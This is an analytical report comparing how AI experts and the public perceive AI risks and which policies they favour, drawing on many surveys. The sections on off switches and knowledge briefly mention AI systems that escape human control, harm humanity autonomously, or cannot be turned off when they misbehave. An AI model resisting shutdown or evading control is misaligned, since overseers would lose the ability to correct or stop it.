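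A question in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's first report, published in November 2025, caused a different problem. The Forecasting Research Institute described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. The third lay between them. The institute asked each expert to predict what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened.

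The experts predicted what share of a future vote each scenario would get, and their average answers were 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The institute first reported these shares as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. The two measures are different, since a candidate who will win 55% of the vote does not have a 55% chance of winning.

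The difference can be large. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a probability *p*, and expects a share *a* of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and a share *b* to choose it if it doesn't. The expert should then predict a share of *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*. With *p* = 5%, *a* = 80% and *b* = 20%, this is 0.04 + 0.19, or 23%. So an expert who gives rapid progress a 5% chance could give the same answer that the institute reported as a 23% chance. The predicted share is sure to match the expert's probability only if the expert expects the whole panel to agree in the end.

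The question was indirect because no measurement will settle whether progress was "rapid", and a later vote gives the organisers something to score the forecasts against. Most of the panel's other questions don't have this problem because they are about events that anyone can check.

After readers objected, the institute corrected the text. It first agreed to clarify that the scenarios were only the best match among the three offered, since experts could not answer "none of these". By early December 2025 it had also rewritten the result as the share of panelists expected to choose each scenario.

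Critics also objected that even the slow scenario described a great deal of progress, which might raise experts' expectations. One of the report's authors replied that "best match" also covered slower outcomes, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. These different readings of the same description suggest that experts who chose the same scenario may have imagined quite different futures.

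### Which findings hold up

Public opinion leans the same way under every wording in Roser's comparison. The finding that people consider existential risks less likely than everyday harms is also fairly reliable, because it appears on both the 2023 percentage slider and Hoes and Gilardi's ten-point scale, even among people who had just read about catastrophe. The ranking of risks by impact is less reliable, because extinction was near the top on one scale and level with immediate harms on the other.

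Exact probabilities of extinction from surveys are too unreliable to use in calculating how much a government should spend on prevention, because changing the question format can lower an estimate by a factor of 750,000. The shares of people who say they are "concerned" or see a "risk" are steadier, but they mean little without the question and the list of possible answers.

Comparisons between experts and the public are most reliable when both groups answer the same question in the same format, as they did in the 2023 survey and in Pew's. Even then, the size of the gap on existential risks is uncertain, because experts and voters may interpret very low percentages differently. The gaps on job losses and human connection in Pew's survey don't depend on tiny probabilities, so they are better evidence of a real disagreement.

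## Why experts and voters differ

Gruetzemacher and colleagues could not tell whether experts rate the risks of AI too low or voters rate them too high. Experts might play down harms that their own work could cause, and vivid subjects such as terrorism might alarm voters. Researchers have proposed several explanations for gaps of this kind, and each predicts a different pattern in the answers:

| Explanation | Predicted pattern |
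|---|---|
| People outside a field react to dread, lack of control and unfamiliarity | The gap is widest for frightening, unfamiliar harms such as terrorism and extinction |
| The experts are mostly young, male and technical | The gap shrinks when experts are compared with similar members of the public |
| Experts expect to benefit from AI | The gap is widest where experts gain and other people lose |
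| Experts are reluctant to see harm in their own work | Experts give low ratings only to harms they might be blamed for |
| Experts trust AI developers more | The gap shrinks between people with equal trust in developers |
| The public overestimates what AI can do | The public expects faster progress than experts do |
| People follow their political side | Left and right differ, and the gap changes as politics changes |

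More than one of these can be true, and different explanations may apply to different risks.

### Dread, control and familiarity

The psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein developed the best-known explanation in the 1970s. For *Rating the Risks* (1979), they asked people to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Respondents gave the safest item a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant 20 times as risky. The lay respondents were students and members of the League of Women Voters and the Active Club, a community service group for business and professional people. Fifteen experts on risk did the same task.

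The students and the League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30, and the Active Club ranked it eighth. The experts ranked it about 20th. They also rated police work and mountain climbing as much less risky than the lay groups did, and surgery, swimming and X-rays as more risky.

The experts' scores closely followed estimates of how many people each hazard killed in a year. *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2009) gives the correlation as 0.92 for the experts and between 0.50 and 0.62 for the lay groups. Squaring these figures shows that annual deaths can account for 85% of the variation in the experts' scores and 25% to 38% of the variation in the lay groups' scores.

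To find out what else lay people considered, Slovic and colleagues had all four groups rate the hazards on nine qualities, such as whether people face the risk by choice, can control it, know it well or dread it. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end on every one. The experts described the hazards in much the same way as everyone else, but their risk scores were unrelated to any of the nine qualities. For the students and League members, dread, deadliness and their own estimates of deaths predicted the risk scores almost perfectly. Slovic's 1987 article *Perception of risk* made this the standard account, in which lay people respond to the character of a hazard and experts to its expected deaths.

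Some of the disagreement over nuclear power was about facts, however. Almost 40% of respondents expected it to cause more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, while an official study of reactor safety estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths. The two figures are not fully comparable, because prompt deaths exclude people who die of cancer years later.

AI seems to fit the description of a dreaded hazard. It is new, few people feel they control it, and some of the possible harms are catastrophic. In the 2023 survey, the gap between experts and voters was wider than usual for misuse by terrorists and for the likelihood of existential risks, as the theory predicts. Pew Research Center's results fit the theory less well, because the widest gap among the specific concerns it asked about was over job loss, a familiar harm that is not usually deadly.

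Voters may also fear other people more than they fear an uncontrollable technology. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. People may judge a harm more severely when they can blame somebody for it, as they can for a terrorist attack.

The other half of the theory, that experts follow annual death figures, is harder to apply to AI because nobody has such figures for AI-enabled terrorism or human extinction. Experts and voters also ranked broad classes of AI risk in a similar order in 2023, whereas the experts and lay groups in 1979 ranked the hazards differently. The AI experts gave lower ratings than the voters, but the 1979 experts gave 26 of the 30 hazards higher scores than any lay group did, because they thought the dangerous items were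 many more times as risky as the safest one.

### Doubts about a distinct expert way of judging

Later researchers questioned whether the 1979 study showed much about experts. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public or more accurately. The 1979 study had only fifteen experts, and no one is an expert on all the hazards they rated, which included spray cans and mountain climbing. Participants were also asked to rate risk in general, so lay people may have included qualities such as dread because they thought the question called for them. If Slovic and colleagues had asked only for the number of deaths, the two groups' answers might have been more alike.

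Most of the later studies found that experts rated risks lower than the public did. These studies covered toxicologists' views of chemicals, nuclear scientists' views of radioactive waste and computer scientists' views of the millennium bug, among others. Rowe and Wright did not dispute those differences, but argued that the experts also differed from the public in social and demographic ways known to affect judgements of risk. The studies therefore could not show that expertise caused the lower ratings.

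The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg also criticised the theory's account of the public. In *Gene Technology in the Eyes of the Public and Experts* (2004), he pointed out that the early studies analysed the average rating of each hazard. Averaging cancels out disagreements between individuals, which makes a theory seem to explain more than it does. When researchers analysed individual answers instead, the qualities of the hazard explained about 20% of the variation in perceived risk, compared with about 70% for averages. Sjöberg also argued that the question on "dread" had mostly measured how severe people thought an accident would be, and that newness mattered very little.

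Sjöberg surveyed 469 members of the Swedish public and 49 experts on gene technology. The experts were much more positive throughout, but similar beliefs were associated with high or low ratings in both groups. Moral objections, a sense that the technology interferes with nature, and doubts about the value of science explained attitudes better than dread or the technology's newness did. Sjöberg concluded that the public's attitudes came from convictions rather than emotion or ignorance.

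The 2023 result looks more like Sjöberg's description than Slovic's. Experts and voters differed mainly in how much risk they saw, and they ranked the broad classes of risk alike. If experts had a completely different idea from voters of what makes something risky, the two rankings should have differed more.

### Who the experts are

The two samples differ in gender and age, which can produce a gap in views even if knowledge of AI makes no difference. In the 2023 survey, about 12% of the experts who gave their gender as male or female were women, compared with about half of the electorate. The experts' average age was 32, and the voters' was 44 before weighting.

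Suppose that, in both groups, men put a risk at 40% on average and women put it at 50%. Because women make up 12% of the experts and 50% of the voters, the experts' average would be 41.2% (0.88 × 40 + 0.12 × 50) and the voters' would be 45%. The voters would appear more worried by almost 4 points, even though experts and voters of the same sex gave the same average ratings. This composition effect equals the difference in the share of women (38 percentage points) multiplied by the difference between women's and men's average ratings.

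By the same calculation, gender would explain the whole gap between an expert estimate of 40% and a voter estimate of 47.5% only if women rated the risk about 20 points higher than men.

Pew Research Center published its results for men and women separately, which allows a direct check. The table shows the share of each group that expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

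| | Men | Women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 63% | 36% | 27 points |
| US adults | 22% | 12% | 10 points |
| Difference between experts and adults | 41 points | 24 points | |

Gender can't be the main cause of the gap, because female experts were more optimistic than men in the general public. About three quarters of the experts were men, judging by the overall expert figure of 56%. If half had been women, that figure would have been about 49.5%, and the gap with the public would have fallen from 39 points to 32.5. Gender therefore accounts for about a sixth of the gap on this question.

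The difference between men and women was wider among the experts in percentage points, but in both groups men were about 1.8 times as likely as women to be optimistic. Pew found similar differences among the experts on other questions. For example, 53% of the men and 30% of the women were more excited than concerned about AI.

The gender mix of a survey sample could also affect which risks look most contested. In *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026), women made up 56% of the people worried about terrorism as a risk of AI, but 46% of those worried about bias. A mostly male sample would therefore understate concern about terrorism relative to bias, which could explain a small part of the extra gap on misuse in the 2023 survey.

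The effect of age is less predictable. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) cites the 2018 survey by Zhang and Dafoe, in which older Americans were less supportive of developing AI. On that evidence, a young expert sample should be less worried than the electorate. But by 2026 adults under 30 had become the age group most likely to expect AI to harm society, so the age difference between the samples could now narrow the gap in concern rather than widen it.

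### What experts stand to gain

About three quarters of Pew's experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with a quarter of the public. People tend to see less risk in things they find useful. *The perception gap* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2012) describes this pattern for radiation. The public worries more than experts do about nuclear power but less about medical X-rays, and the article attributes these differences partly to whether people appreciate the direct benefits and trust those in charge.

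*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) reports how 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 members of the public rated the risks and benefits of 71 possible developments in AI. The scores in the table are positions on a scale that includes negative values, so they are not probabilities.

| Average rating | Experts | Public | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely within ten years | 25.2 | 12.7 | 12.5 |
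| Risky | 19.3 | 34.7 | −15.4 |
| Useful | 15.3 | −5.2 | 20.5 |
| Positive overall | −4.0 | −19.7 | 15.7 |

The two groups disagreed more about AI's benefits than about its risks. Among the public, people who saw less benefit also tended to see more risk, with a correlation of −0.64. The correlation was −0.30 among the experts, who seem to have judged benefits and risks more separately. Neither correlation shows that seeing few benefits makes people see more risk, since a general dislike of AI would lead people to report both.

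Benefits may explain the pattern in Pew's survey better than dread does. The gap was widest on jobs, where AI may raise the value of an AI researcher's skills while threatening other people's work. There was no gap on bias and almost none on inaccurate information, neither of which obviously helps experts. But experts who expect to benefit from AI don't always expect everyone else to. According to McClain and colleagues, 64% of the female experts thought AI would benefit them personally, while 36% thought it would benefit the country.

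### Reluctance to see harm in one's own work

In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication*, Sjöberg (2006) found that experts generally see risks much as other people do, but give drastically lower ratings to risks they are responsible for managing.

In a 1994 study by Sjöberg and Drottz-Sjöberg, described in CARISMAND's *The difference in perceptions of risk between experts and non-experts*, experts on nuclear waste rated the risk from every hazard of nuclear technology as low. Yet they rated the risk from radon, a natural radioactive gas, as high as the public did. If their training had made them calmer about radiation in general, they should have been calmer about radon too. The result is consistent with a reluctance to see danger in one's own industry, but the experts may also have been right about both nuclear technology and radon.

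A survey on nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small materials, supports the same conclusion. *Perceptions of risk from nanotechnologies and trust in stakeholders* reports that 66% of the public saw a risk to health, compared with 27% of academics and 5% of business people. The 5% is one person out of 20, but the confidence intervals for business people and academics do not overlap, either on health or on the use of nanotechnology in food, where 20% of business people and 55% of academics saw a risk. Business people may have seen less risk because they stood to profit, or people who saw little risk may have been more willing to go into the business.

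The evidence on AI is weaker. Industry and academic researchers gave the same median chance of extinction in the survey by Grace and colleagues, but both groups build AI. The pattern across risks in 2023 also fits this explanation poorly. Researchers who wanted to protect their reputations would have most reason to play down accidents and bias, which come directly from the systems they design, but the extra gap was on misuse, where terrorists would take much of the blame.

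Asking AI researchers and voters also about unrelated dangers, such as pandemics and earthquakes, would be a better test. If the researchers rated only AI lower than voters did, that would suggest a blind spot about their own field, or special knowledge of it. If they rated every danger lower, the cause would more likely be their age, their gender or how they use rating sliders. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked only about AI, so their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

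### Trust in developers and in science

People who trust those in charge of a technology have less reason to fear it. Palm and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Yang and others in which people who trusted scientists more also supported developing AI more and saw its balance of risks and benefits more favourably. In their own survey of 1,330 US adults in May 2024, Palm and colleagues found that concern about AI varied with general trust in science.

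Trust in companies is a less convincing explanation for why experts worry less than voters. In the 2023 survey, about 26% of voters and 15% of experts wanted the companies developing AI to manage most of the risks. If experts worried less because they trusted developers more, a larger share of experts than voters should have chosen the companies. However, the question was about who should be responsible, and an expert might think a company competent but still want somebody else to oversee it.

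Sjöberg's research suggests that trust in science matters more than trust in particular people. When researchers measured trust and perceived risk with ordinary rating scales, trust in organisations and experts explained only about 15% of the variation in perceived risk. People may consider experts honest and capable but still think the science is too immature to rule out a disaster. Voters could easily see AI this way. If so, developers can't close the gap between voters and experts just by seeming more trustworthy, because voters doubt that anyone knows enough about AI.

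### What each group knows about AI

In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's forecasts, the public expected slower AI progress than experts did. Experts also rated the 71 developments in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* as more likely to happen within ten years than the public did. Both results are evidence against the common explanation that experts and voters differ because the public overestimates how powerful AI is.

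A narrower version of the explanation could still be true. People might underestimate AI at ordinary tasks such as driving but overestimate its ability to escape human control. The forecasts do not rule this out, because they mostly concern useful abilities.

Another possibility is that familiarity makes people calmer. Palm and colleagues review three studies that support it:

- Said and others found in Germany that people who knew more about AI saw lower risks and more benefits.
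- O'Shaughnessy and others found that US graduate students in computing or analytics were more positive about AI than the public.
- Horowitz and others found that people with more knowledge and experience of AI were more willing to support its use in cars and surgery, but not in autonomous weapons.

Knowledge of AI may reassure people mainly about accidents and errors, because they learn how well the technology works. This could explain the exception for weapons, which are dangerous even when they work well.

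These studies also can't show that learning about AI changes people's minds, since people who like AI have more reason to study and use it. *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* reports that 26% of people who were optimistic about AI's effect on society used generative AI frequently, compared with 13% of people who saw AI as a big risk to society. Optimism could be the cause or the result of using it. The American public's overall attitudes barely changed as chatbots spread between 2024 and 2026, which suggests that use alone doesn't make people more hopeful.

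Different kinds of knowledge about AI may also have opposite effects on how much people worry. Using a chatbot every day teaches someone what it does well, while reading about loss of control gives them reasons for concern. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, the researchers who had thought most about smarter-than-human machines gave higher estimates of extinction risk. Some experts may therefore worry less than voters because they know AI's practical uses well but have spent little time on its possible dangers.

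### Political sides

Explanations that treat the public as one group have become less accurate since 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* gives the share of Americans concerned about AI causing the end of humanity:

| Group | 2023 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |
| Average of the two | 43.5% | 52.5% |

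Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose by 19 points among liberals and fell by one point among conservatives, so the average of the two groups rose by 9 points. Liberals and conservatives gave similar answers in 2023, but by 2026 they were 17 points apart.

The partisan split extends beyond the risk of extinction. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans thought the risks of AI were very serious. The 24-point gap between Democrats and Republicans is larger than the 20-point gap Pew found between experts and the public on human connection, though the questions measured different things.

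AI's qualities alone can't explain this trend, because liberals and conservatives live with the same technology. More powerful systems or more alarming news should have worried both. Political leaders, news sources or attitudes to technology companies may have led the two sides to interpret the same events differently. The more worried side has also changed. Palm and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Castelo and Ward that linked conservatism with distrust of AI, but by 2026 liberals were more worried.

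Gruetzemacher and colleagues weighted their voters by party and 2020 vote, so their average should reflect the political balance of the electorate in October 2023. A new survey would need to report Democrats and Republicans separately, because a combined average could understate most Democrats' concern and overstate most Republicans'. It would also need to report experts by political leaning, because a gap between mostly liberal researchers and the whole electorate could partly reflect politics.

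### Which group is closer to the truth

Knowing why people hold an opinion does not show whether it is right. An AI researcher with a financial reason to play down a risk may still be right that it is small, and a frightened voter may be right that a danger is real. Even a survey that perfectly separated the effects of dread, gender, incentives and politics would not show whether experts or voters had the better estimates.

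Experts do not always make good estimates. Bolger and Wright (1994) reviewed earlier research and found that experts performed well in six studies and poorly in nine. Wright and colleagues argue that experts judge well only when the task matches what they actually do and they get regular feedback. Weather forecasters meet both conditions. Professional blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but they were no better than lay people at judging how often certain hands occur, apparently because they had no reason to notice.

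Life insurance is a closer comparison with AI. In *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, Wright, Bolger and Rowe asked university students and underwriters, who assess applicants for life insurance, to judge the risk of various causes of death. The students' direct estimates were no worse than the underwriters', and both groups overestimated the risks. The underwriters did better only on some comparisons between pairs of causes. Underwriters get little feedback, since an applicant they accept may die 20 years into a 25-year policy. Insurers also train junior underwriters to match the judgements of senior ones, which produces agreement but not necessarily accuracy.

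AI researchers have even less feedback on societal-scale risks, and precautions can hide what feedback there is. Wright and colleagues describe a waiter who guesses that mean-looking customers won't tip, serves them poorly, gets no tip and concludes that the guess was right. By contrast, if warnings about AI lead a government to prevent a disaster, they could look exaggerated because the disaster didn't happen.

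Researchers will be able to settle some of the disagreement by comparing forecasts of job losses or major cyber attacks with what happens, as long as the questions define those events precisely. They can't do the same for extinction, because nobody would be left to check the forecast if it came true, and survival would be consistent with both a 1% and a 20% risk. Ratings of impact also depend on values, so experts and voters could agree on how much privacy people will lose and still disagree about whether the loss is moderate or catastrophic.

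## What experts and voters want done

People who rate a risk highly don't always want a law against it, since they may expect the law to fail or to cost too much. Gruetzemacher and colleagues therefore asked about policy separately, in two forced-choice questions, one on who should manage the risks of AI and one on how fast development should go. Experts and voters both preferred international oversight, but voters wanted slower development.

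### Who should manage the risks

| Who should manage most of the risks | Voters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| International agreements and organisations | More than half | More than half |
| Companies developing AI | About 26% | About 15% |
| National governments | Less than 24% | Less than 35% |

The figures for national governments are upper limits that follow from the other two rows. Within those limits, voters chose national governments less often than experts did, and chose companies more often.

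The gap of 11 percentage points on companies is barely larger than its margin of error of 9.7 points.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report three degrees of freedom for their statistical test on this question, but a table of two groups and three answers has only (2 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 2. Degrees of freedom are the number of cells in the table that can vary freely once the totals are fixed. Three would fit a table with four answers, so they may have counted skipped questions or "don't know" as an answer, or the number may be a misprint. If they used a chi-squared test, the usual choice for such a table, the error would not have made an insignificant difference look significant, because the test statistic must exceed 7.81 to be significant at the 5% level with three degrees of freedom, but only 5.99 with two.

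A bigger problem is that the international option was so broad, covering treaties, intergovernmental bodies and non-governmental organisations. National governments sign treaties and usually enforce them through their own laws, whereas a non-governmental organisation can publish standards but can't fine anyone. A voter who distrusts governments and an expert who wants them to sign a treaty could both have chosen this option. The majority for international oversight might have disappeared if respondents had been able to choose between the three.

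Choosing companies isn't necessarily a sign of trust either. In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. The 24% who had at least some trust is close to the 26% of voters who chose companies in 2023, but nobody has asked the same people both questions.

National regulators did better in a survey that listed more kinds of institution. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked US adults who should determine the development of AI that matches or surpasses human experts. The top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations, with AI companies fourth. The wording may explain the difference, if people associate "regulatory agencies" with inspectors and "national governments" with politicians. The institute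 campaigns for a pause in AI development, so its choice of questions deserves some caution.

Other polls have found less agreement. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that registered voters in a Fox News poll broadly supported caution but agreed little on who should regulate AI. The risk specialists in the 2025 Delphi study gave AI developers and governments the most responsibility for reducing the risks, but that responsibility can mean doing the work rather than supervising it.

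### How fast development should go

Most Americans still want AI development to slow down. When the Quinnipiac University Poll offered respondents four options for what US companies should do in September 2026, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News found similar results that month, with most people preferring a slowdown to a stop.

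*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, about a quarter thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it too slow. In the Quinnipiac poll, 77% wanted a stop or a slowdown, 13 points more. This may be partly because AP-NORC asked about AI technology in general. Someone can be content with the spread of chatbots and still want companies to take more time over their most powerful systems.

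Support for a complete stop varies much more than support for going slower:

| Poll | What respondents could support | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, published October 2025 | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two thirds |
| Politico, September 2026 | A pause, rather than continuing because of the benefits | 48% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | A stop until safety can be evaluated, rather than a slowdown or two other options | 30% |

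Support for a pause is lowest where people could choose a slowdown instead, so many supporters of a pause may mainly want more caution. Timing is unlikely to explain the drop in support, because public concern about AI did not decline over that year.

Most of the demand for a slower pace also predates the alarming news of September 2026. In February, Pew Research Center found that 63% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast. *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026) describes a Fox News poll from early in the year in which six in ten voters gave a similar answer and a third thought the pace was about right.

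In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. A law that slowed development would therefore have some support in both parties, but Republican legislators would face a more divided group of voters.

There is no equally recent survey of what AI experts think about the pace. In October 2026, Fortune published an Associated Press report that leaders of major AI companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up. If ordinary researchers have moved in the same direction, the gap with voters may have narrowed since 2023. But the views of a few executives are weak evidence of what thousands of researchers think, and a company can favour a slowdown partly because it would also restrain competitors.

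### Safety rules

Support for safety rules is higher than support for a pause. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who thought it very important. In the same poll, 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed them.

"Guardrails" could mean anything from age limits on chatbots to licences for developers, so near-unanimous support for them gives a legislator little guidance. Independent standards are more specific, but supporters may still disagree about who should write them and whether a company that fails to meet them should have to withdraw its product.

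The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 86% of 1,007 likely voters surveyed on 10 and 11 June wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Majorities in both parties also preferred mandatory safety standards to a deregulatory approach.

Voters may be asking for an off switch that engineers don't yet know how to guarantee. In Field's survey, no group of experts agreed on average that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly. A legislature could still require companies to show that they can shut a system down under specified conditions.

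An off switch would also do little to stop people from using AI to harm humanity, since a terrorist who uses AI to design a weapon won't switch it off. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about this danger, and 33% about autonomous AI agents harming humanity. Limits on who can use dangerous capabilities would address misuse more directly, while tests of how a system behaves without supervision would do more about autonomous agents.

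The public also wants several things that can conflict. According to Fortune, about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Most also rated economic growth and limiting environmental harm that highly. About half did so for innovation, and slightly fewer for competing with China.

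Respondents rated each aim separately, so they did not have to choose between, say, growth and truck drivers' jobs. Democrats and Republicans gave similar ratings to human control, worker protection and innovation. Republicans put more weight on growth and on competing with China, and Democrats on the environment.

### Jobs and income

The evidence comparing experts with the public is better on economic policy. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026: 69 economists, 27 AI industry professionals, 25 AI policy professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The researchers described six policies, nearly all with the tax that would pay for them, and asked whether the United States should adopt each. The table shows the share of each group who said yes, either as described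 or with minor changes, and combines the industry and policy professionals as "AI experts".

| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining worth up to $25,000 a year for two years, from a small payroll tax | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| Unemployment benefits of 75% of former salary for up to 18 months, from higher employer payroll taxes | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
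| Basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult, from a 15% value-added tax (VAT) | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| Federal spending of 0.4% of GDP to speed up AI, from a 0.7% VAT | 34.6% | 55.8% | 21.1% | 44.6% |
| A tax on heavy AI electricity users, paid out to consumers | 30.5% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 55.2% |
| A federal job at $15 an hour or more for any adult who wants one, from a 0.5% VAT | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

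Karger and colleagues give economists' support for speeding up AI as 55.8% in their text but 34.6% in their chart. The chart is probably right. A share of 55.8% matches 29 of the 52 AI experts, so the figure in the text most likely belongs to that group.

The public supported all six policies more than the economists did, but both groups ranked retraining first and unemployment benefits second. The widest gap, 43 points, was on the job guarantee. This fits the earlier finding that the public worries much more than experts do about losing jobs to AI.

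Karger and colleagues conclude that experts favour targeted measures, while the public also supports broad ones such as a job guarantee and a basic income. The evidence for this difference is strong on the job guarantee but weaker on basic income. Economists were 37.4% in favour of a basic income and 38.2% against, while the public was 47.9% in favour and 30.3% against. The 10.5-point difference in support is within the margin of error, which is about 12 points even before allowing for weighting.

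The economists rejected the job guarantee even though they expected it to raise the share of people working or looking for work by more than any of the other five policies. They must therefore have objected to something other than its effect on employment, such as its cost or the kind of work the government would provide. They expected basic income to lower the share of people working or looking for work by two percentage points by 2030 and to have no effect on economic growth.

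The experts' views also differed by profession. The AI experts were more than twice as likely as the economists to support the job guarantee, and they were the only group in which a majority wanted the government to fund faster AI development. A government that asked experts whether to provide this funding would get a different answer from people who work in AI companies and think tanks than from economists and superforecasters.

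The public's 44.6% support for spending to speed up AI is harder to explain, because most Americans think AI is already moving too fast. Some people may want the government to develop AI but not trust companies to do it. The people surveyed may also have been unusually favorable to AI, because Karger and colleagues recruited them through a website for paid online studies rather than at random.

Pay for the survey may have influenced the answers on jobs. Members of the public received $30 at first and later $40 for a survey that took eight hours on average. Anyone who took that long earned at most $5 an hour, while the economists received $100 an hour. People willing to work for $5 an hour may be more attracted than most to a guaranteed job at $15 an hour.

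The expert samples have weaknesses as well. Only 147 (3%) of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey, and some of those did not meet the criteria for the final sample. Just 35% of the economists came from North America, although the policies were for the United States. Weighting raised North Americans' influence to match their share of the economists invited.

### Wanting rules from a government they distrust

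Many Americans want the government to regulate AI but doubt that it will regulate it well. An Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026 found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 74% thought the government was not doing enough, up from 69% in April 2025. Yet 63% of voters in the Fox News poll that Bevan describes lacked confidence in the federal government to regulate AI properly.

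A poll from 13 to 15 May by CBS News (2026) measured the same doubt in another way:

| Will US government policy ensure appropriate use of AI? | Share |
|---|---|
| Certainly will | 6% |
| Probably will | 26% |
| Probably will not | 47% |
| Certainly will not | 20% |

Many people must both want rules and doubt the government. If 86% of a population support independent standards and 67% doubt that government policy will ensure appropriate use, at least 53% hold both views, because 86 + 67 exceeds 100 by 53. These figures come from different polls, so the exact overlap is uncertain, but it is too large for a few confused respondents to explain.

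The two views are compatible, because CBS asked what the government will do, while Quinnipiac asked what companies should have to do. People who think the government has ignored AI may have little confidence in it and want stricter rules for the same reason. They would presumably gain confidence if Congress passed a strict law, but people who think officials are incompetent or paid by the industry might not.

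The word "independent" may also increase support. Voters can support standards written by engineers or scientists while distrusting the politicians who would put them into law. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Distrust of AI companies also increases support, since people may prefer a regulator they doubt to companies they trust even less. In the May CBS poll, 78% thought AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power, and the same share thought the companies wanted to replace workers.

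Some of the distrust is directed at whoever is in power. According to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would work, while Republicans were divided. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. A new administration could reverse the partisan pattern but would be unlikely to remove all of the distrust. Dreksler and colleagues reported in January 2025 that surveys from before Trump returned to office had often found that trust in governments to manage AI was not high.

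Researchers surveyed local US policymakers in 2022, and again in 2023 after the release of ChatGPT. Most supported government oversight of AI and favoured policies on data privacy and on unemployment caused by AI, but many felt underprepared and too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Respondents expected AI to bring more surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, but also benefits for innovation and infrastructure.

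Many local officials supported regulation but doubted the government's ability to carry it out, as much of the public does. Because these officials work in government, their doubt can't be attributed to ignorance of how government works. However, they don't write national AI law, and their answers are now at least three years old.

### Support when people learn the cost

The polls described here give only a rough idea of how much a rule's cost reduces support for it, because none of them compared support for the same rule between two random groups, only one of which was told the cost.

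In the September Quinnipiac poll, 91% wanted guardrails and 86% supported independent standards even if they slowed development. The five-point difference doesn't show how much the prospect of a slowdown reduced support, because the two questions also asked about different policies. People who think AI is moving too fast might support the standards partly because they could slow it down.

The AP-NORC result suggests that support for the standards extends well beyond the people who want AI to slow down anyway. If 64% of Americans would welcome a slowdown and all of them supported the standards, the remaining 22 points of the 86% support would have to come from the 36% who did not think AI was moving too fast. At least six in ten of that group would then have accepted a slower pace that they had no obvious reason to want. This estimate is rough because it combines two polls.

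Competition with China is a more serious test because even cautious voters may not want to lose it. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favored developing AI carefully to manage the risks, and two in ten favored developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. In 2026, Change Research also found majority support for stricter rules when it warned respondents that the US might lose its lead. Neither pollster mentioned what losing might mean, such as a weaker military or lower wages.

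In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 77% of voters considered it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and most put protecting the public interest ahead of promoting innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But "innovation" is abstract, and voters might answer differently about a rule whose effects were easier to picture, such as a two-year delay to a medical tool or a higher price for software they use at work.

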